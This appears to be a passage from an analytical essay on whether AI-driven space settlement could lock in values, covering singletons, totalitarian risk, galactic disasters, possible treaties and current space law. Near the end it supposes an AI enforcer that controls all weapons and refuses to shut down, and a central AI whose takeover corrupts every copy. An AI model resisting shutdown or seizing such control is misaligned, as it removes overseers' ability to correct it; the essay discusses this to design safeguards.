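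Hanson adds in his Overcoming Bias review that any power from Earth would face competition from expanding aliens in roughly a billion years. This is an objection to the claim that lock-in could last for ever, but Finnveden and colleagues would still count a billion years as lock-in.

### How much this century might settle

In the Forethought essay, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of that drop will come from causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity.

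Variance measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. If the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, the variance is 2,500. Cutting it by a third leaves about 1,670, which is what someone in 2100 would calculate if one outcome had become 79 per cent likely and the other 21 per cent. The expected fall would also be a third if this century had a one in three chance of settling the outcome completely and a two in three chance of settling nothing.

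The estimate rests on several judgements. In August 2025, MacAskill cited forecasts on the website Metaculus that put the chance of artificial general intelligence arriving at 77 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. He thought it more likely than not that explosive growth would follow, and put the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three. He also expected such an explosion to concentrate power, give the powerful the means and motive to keep it, and bring the settlement of space much closer.

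He doesn't show how he gets from these judgements to one third. For example, a 90 per cent chance of the AI, a 60 per cent chance that explosive growth follows, and a 60 per cent chance that somebody then settles nearly everything that matters would give 32 per cent. If the last chance were only 10 per cent, the result would be about 5 per cent. Most of the objections to lock-in concern that last step, for which there is also the least historical evidence.

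## Whether a single controller is desirable, and what agreements could replace it

If the first settlers' values might last for a billion years, it matters a great deal whether one controller or many choose them. Bostrom says a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and gives reasons for and against creating one.

A good singleton could solve problems that independent powers may be unable to. It could end arms races, which are expensive even when they don't lead to war, and prevent the wasteful race to settle space that Hanson's model predicts. It could also change which traits succeed, so that competition doesn't push people into ways of living that nobody wants. The remaining benefit Bostrom lists is protection against inequality, since a state or small group with a decisive technological lead might harm everyone else or take enormous resources for itself. That state or group might become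 a singleton by doing so, which makes this an argument for creating one beforehand, on fairer terms.

The main argument against a singleton is that if it goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad. Today other countries limit the damage when one state fails. They may overtake or invade it, and some of its people may emigrate. Foreign inventions reach it, and the example of more successful societies can inspire reform. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to limit the damage in these ways. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies within itself to reduce this danger, but it could abolish them if it later went bad.

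Suppose any ruler has a 10 per cent chance of turning out terribly. With one ruler, there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone lives under terrible rule. With 100 independent rulers, each governing an equal share of people, about ten will probably be terrible, and it is almost impossible that all of them will be. The expected share of people under terrible rule is 10 per cent either way, so the choice depends on how the rulers affect one another. Having many is better if good rulers can reform or rescue the bad ones, but having one may be better if a single bad ruler can ruin all the others.

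### Tyranny without neighbours

In a 2008 post on Econlib, Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000. This estimate includes futures in which no world government forms. If the chance of any world government forming in that period were 20 per cent, his estimate would imply a one in four chance that it would become a lasting tyranny.

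In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, he starts from how briefly the worst regimes lasted. Nazi rule ended in military defeat after less than 13 years, and the Soviet and Chinese regimes softened after Stalin and Mao died. To last, such a regime needs successors who still believe in it. But while freer countries exist, it must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn weakens their belief. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant.

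According to the overview *Stable totalitarianism*, totalitarian states have typically fallen through war, resistance or failed succession. A singleton would have no foreign enemies. If it also had loyal machines as soldiers and a ruler who never died, none of these would be likely to bring it down. The short duration of past regimes is therefore poor evidence about how long such a singleton would last.

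Even a democratic world government would remove one protection against harmful policies, because people could no longer "vote with their feet" by moving to another country, as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out.

Caplan warns that uniting against global dangers could be more dangerous than the dangers themselves. Whether it would be depends on how large those dangers are. In 2008, only nuclear war gave him pause among the dangers covered in the book he had contributed to. Someone much more worried about AI could accept his 5 per cent estimate and still want a world government. But his warning is a good reason to look for narrower agreements first.

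### Whether expansion would lead to war or tyranny

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space would make both war and tyranny more likely. In *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, Milligan (2024) describes Deudney's four main worries. Weapons in space could make nuclear war more likely, and building large projects there could push the world towards a single authoritarian state. Someone could use the technology for diverting asteroids to aim one at Earth. And a colony on Mars might eventually fight a devastating war with Earth. Deudney wants humanity to give up ambitious expansion for at least several centuries, but would keep satellites that monitor the climate and arms treaties.

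Deudney has called for some form of world government on Earth. In his argument, as discussed in *Brightening the Skies* (Crawford, 2022), such a government would have little need for powerful armed forces if it had no human rivals elsewhere. Once there were independent colonies, however, it would be one government among several, and fear of the others could turn it into a tyranny.

Crawford proposes including every colony in a federation from the start. Colonies would run their own affairs, while the federal government would keep the peace and protect individual rights. He notes that 37 states joined the original 13 in the United States and that none became totalitarian. This precedent is only partly reassuring, since many of those states allowed slavery until the federal government won a civil war.

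He also answers the objection that the Solar System is too big to govern. A message from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787, while one from Earth takes at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars and five hours to reach Pluto. But the comparison fails beyond the Solar System, because a message to the nearest star would take about 220 weeks. If the federation could prevent colonies from seceding, it would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, although one with divided powers.

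Milligan doubts that humanity could give up expansion even if it should. He thinks there is no political way to achieve this, and that even a tenfold increase in the danger would not create one. He adds that technology for steering an asteroid towards Earth could also steer it away, so the greatest danger might be temporary. According to an article in The Space Review, asteroids would make poor weapons anyway.

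In 2018, the philosopher Phil Torres (now Émile Torres) made a broader argument against settling space in the journal *Futures* and summarised it in Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*. Torres argued that settlers on different worlds would evolve, redesign themselves and form separate cultures until they could hardly understand one another. Unable to trust their neighbours, they would build defences, which those neighbours might take for preparations to attack.

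On Earth, governments can break this cycle among their citizens by punishing attackers. Torres thinks no government could do so in space, because its police would arrive far too late. Torres also expects deterrence to fail because, as Gwern argued, a victim might not know who had attacked it. The *Futures* article concludes that every second of delay in settling space is "immensely desirable".

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) objects that the argument only shows nobody could rule out a terrible war. Distance also removes reasons to fight, because colonies 200 light-years apart would have their own resources and little reason to care what the others did. This is convincing for distant colonies, but less so for close neighbours that can threaten one another.

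The astronomer Milan Ćirković gave a longer reply in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He argues that aggression comes from natural selection, so minds that no longer evolve that way would probably be more peaceful. But he also argues that an AI whose goal was to make as many spaceships as possible would defeat one whose goal was to make paperclips, and would spread its values through the universe. That is also natural selection, so by his own account competition could continue even after the aggressive instincts it produced are gone.

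His points about strategy are better. Like Sandberg, he expects that defenders could destroy whatever an invader had come to take. Even if 99 per cent of the galaxy's stars had owners, billions of others would be free for anyone who wanted more. He also doubts that anyone could build a weapon that could destroy a galaxy. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, which is the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns.

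Ćirković also objects on moral grounds that if the risk of war justifies suppressing differences between people in space, it also justifies suppressing those differences on Earth, where enemies are much closer together. He blames history's worst atrocities on attempts to impose uniformity, and suggests in a footnote that every realistic singleton might be repugnant for the same reason. That seems too strong, because a singleton that controlled only weapons could let people differ in almost everything else.

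His last objection is that aliens might settle the universe if humans didn't. If Torres is right that expansion produces aggressive powers, Earth would be an easy target for those aliens, so staying at home would protect humanity only if no aliens were within reach.

### When one settlement can endanger all the others

Stone argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) that enough independent settlements would almost inevitably cause a disaster that could spread through a whole galaxy. The possible causes include vacuum decay, which would change the laws of physics as it spread; hostile self-replicating machines; faster-than-light travel, if it is possible; and ideas so harmful and contagious that they could bring down civilisations.

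If each of N independent settlements has a chance p of causing such a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The table uses a p of one in a million.

| Independent settlements | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

This weakens one of Ćirković's arguments. He says that a risk people create is acceptable if it is smaller than the largest natural risk they can't avoid. He takes that natural risk to be an asteroid impact that causes human extinction, at about 1 in 100 million a year. The rule is sensible for one planet, but if each of a billion settlements imposed a risk of that size on everyone, there would be ten disasters a year on average.

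In *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), Stone puts the chance that such dangers exist and could destroy a galactic civilisation at 20 to 70 per cent "depending on the day". He thinks one of the strongest rebuttals is that advanced civilisations might all reach the same moral conclusions or be run by similar AI systems. The settlements would then not decide independently, so if one refused to take such risks, the others probably would too. But they could still have accidents, and a mistake in their shared reasoning would affect them all.

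A commenter on the 2025 essay argued that a civilisation with even one Dyson swarm would be almost impossible to destroy unless people are badly wrong about physics. This is a good reply to most of Stone's list, but vacuum decay is the hardest case for it, because some calculations based on known particle physics suggest that the universe's present state may not be completely stable.

Another commenter expected some probes to escape by flying apart at nearly the speed of light, but speed alone wouldn't save them. If a probe at 99 per cent of light speed had a 1,000-year lead, a disaster spreading at light speed would catch it about 100,000 years after the probe's launch. The commenter also says that the expansion of space could eventually put some settlements permanently out of reach, but this would protect only those billions of light-years from the disaster. Some part of humanity might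 survive, but every settlement in the same galaxy as the disaster would be lost.

### Agreements that might replace a ruler

People who fear both a galactic disaster and a universal tyranny might prefer an agreement that limits only the most dangerous actions. Such an agreement needs someone to detect violations and someone to stop them, but whoever can do both everywhere may already be a singleton.

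| Agreement | Who would verify it | Who would enforce it | Is it a singleton? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause on settling other stars | Inspectors at every large launcher, and telescopes | The main powers together | Only if no power could withdraw |
| A long reflection before expansion | The same inspectors, plus a body that decides when it is over | The same powers | Probably, if that body can keep everyone at home |
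| An agreed division of the stars | Each owner's probes | Each owner, by defending its share | No |
| A treaty enforced by AI | Experts from every side, before the AI takes over | The AI | Yes, if it controls all major weapons |
| Rules built into every probe | Inspectors before launch, then machines in each settlement | Those machines, with help from neighbours | Only if the rules also settle disputes over territory |

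A pause on launches could fail if a single launch went undetected, because one replicator could eventually fill a galaxy. A fast launch would be hard to hide, since bringing one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-ton probes to 80 per cent of light speed within a day would take about 500 times the power humanity uses. But if a working replicator could fit in a 10 kg probe, bringing it to 1 per cent of light speed over a year would take only 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a single large wind turbine supplies. With a 500-ton replicator, it would take 71 gigawatts, roughly twice Britain's average electricity use. These figures leave out losses and the fuel for stopping. A pause would therefore become much harder to police as replicators got lighter.

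The slow probe would take 420 years to reach even the nearest star. If the enforcers found out where it was going, they could send a craft at a tenth of light speed up to 378 years later and still arrive first. But they would have to know about the launch. If 100 groups each tried once and inspectors caught 99 per cent of attempts, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one escaped.

**A long reflection.** Ord has recommended that humanity work out what it wants to do with the universe before spreading through it. A delay of 1,000 years would put only about one part in five million of the reachable universe out of range. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that making an existential catastrophe one percentage point less likely would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

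Waiting to settle space may not be a loss. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevented, not counting happiness. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, Gottlieb (2023) argues that whether to focus on preventing extinction or preventing suffering depends partly on whether the future is likely to contain more good than bad. A long reflection would give people time to study that question.

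The greater difficulty is ending the reflection. If everyone had to agree to end it, a single objector could prolong it forever. If a council decided when to end it, its members would lose their power to stop people from leaving as soon as they declared it finished. They could keep finding reasons to continue, and nobody could leave to escape them.

Two powers could agree that each would settle half the galaxy. If defenders have the advantage, neither would need a court or a shared army to protect its half once it had occupied it. Before then, cheating would be very hard to detect, because telescopes on Earth would see a trespasser 50,000 light-years away 50,000 years late. Each side could reduce this problem by putting an observer on every probe the other launched. But the agreement would not stop either power from torturing its own population or causing a disaster that crossed the border.

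**A treaty enforced by AI** is better suited to dangers that cross borders. Stone considers a limit on how many stars any power may own, set low enough that none could gather the energy for a galactic disaster. One enforcer would be allowed to own more. If defence takes a fifth of the resources that attack does, the enforcer would need six stars to overwhelm a power that owned one. It could police roughly 95 star systems from one base before a new settlement became established, so it would need about 6 per cent of the stars. But a few of the other powers could defeat it by joining forces. Stone accepts that the enforcer would have to oversee communications and draw borders, which he thinks conflicts with free will. The enforcer would in effect be a singleton, with the dangers that Caplan describes.

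Stone also considers leaving enforcement to the owners, who would join forces against anyone who exceeded the limit. That would avoid a central ruler, but among billions of civilisations, some would probably decide the limit was foolish and pool their resources.

**Rules built into every probe** could be much narrower. Stone quotes a proposal to put a monitoring system in every settlement. It would look only for preparations for a galactic disaster, alert others if it found any, and delete everything else. Stone also suggests sending the same AI to every star and updating it from a centre as people discovered new dangers. The narrow monitor seems much better, because a fault or takeover at the centre could corrupt every copy of the AI. The monitor would also leave each settlement free to govern itself, although neighbours would still have to act on its warnings.

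Even so, it would work only if every probe carried it, so the main powers would need to control departures from the Solar System at least until the approved probes had settled the territory. They could do this jointly without a common government, but only if each let the others inspect its launchers.

### What space law covers in 2026

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the main space powers have joined, is the nearest thing to a constitution for space. Article II forbids states to take any part of space as their own, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. No state may therefore claim the Moon, the Sun or a planet around another star. The treaty is unclear on whether a company may keep what it mines.

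The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 lets American citizens own and sell resources they extract from asteroids and elsewhere in space, while declaring that the country claims no sovereignty there. The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries first signed in 2020, state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. Dozens of countries have signed since, but China and Russia have not, and the accords are not legally binding.

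The United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space has a working group to develop recommended principles for using space resources, with a plan of work that runs until 2027. The committee works by consensus. Even if the UN General Assembly adopted the principles in a resolution, they would not bind states as a treaty does.

None of these rules limits how much sunlight a country or company may collect. A state could build a Dyson swarm without claiming the Sun, because the treaty leaves everyone free to use outer space. If the collectors might shade someone else's, the treaty would require consultation but give the other side no veto. The rules also don't ban self-replicating machines or launches to other stars. A company needs permission from its own government, which doesn't need approval from anyone else. A state can also leave the treaty on one year's notice, much less time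 than it would need to build a full swarm.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes several ways to fill these gaps. States could ban the use of certain kinds or quantities of space resources, or require international approval first. New space laws could also require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the Solar System or owns anything outside it. He thinks such a requirement might meet little resistance, presumably because the people who negotiate these laws consider rapid expansion very unlikely within 10 to 30 years.

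Another version of the clause would allow journeys to other stars only for science. Inspectors would then have to judge what a probe was for, and a research probe that could copy itself could also settle a galaxy. Banning replicators on such journeys would be simpler, because inspectors would only have to check what was on board.

MacAskill also suggests rules that take effect only when some event occurs, such as the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. States might accept these more readily because the rules would not constrain them today. But if industry in space grew 3.7-fold a year, as Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm does, it would go from 1 per cent of the size of today's economy on Earth to matching it in about three and a half years. Governments would have to agree on the detailed rules and train the inspectors before the event occurred.

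He proposes that major laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, to reduce the danger of making a bad decision permanent. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began in 1964 under temporary agreements, and their being temporary helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. Negotiations on permanent agreements began after five years and took another four years. If AI made events move much faster, a law could expire after computers had done a fixed amount of work instead of after a fixed number of years.

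An expiry date suits a pause well, because governments can renew the pause if they are still unsure. It offers less protection against an enforcer that controls all the weapons, because the enforcer could refuse to stop. The signatories would have to ensure that the enforcer's machines shut down unless several signatories separately renewed its authority, and test the shutdown while they still had their own armies.
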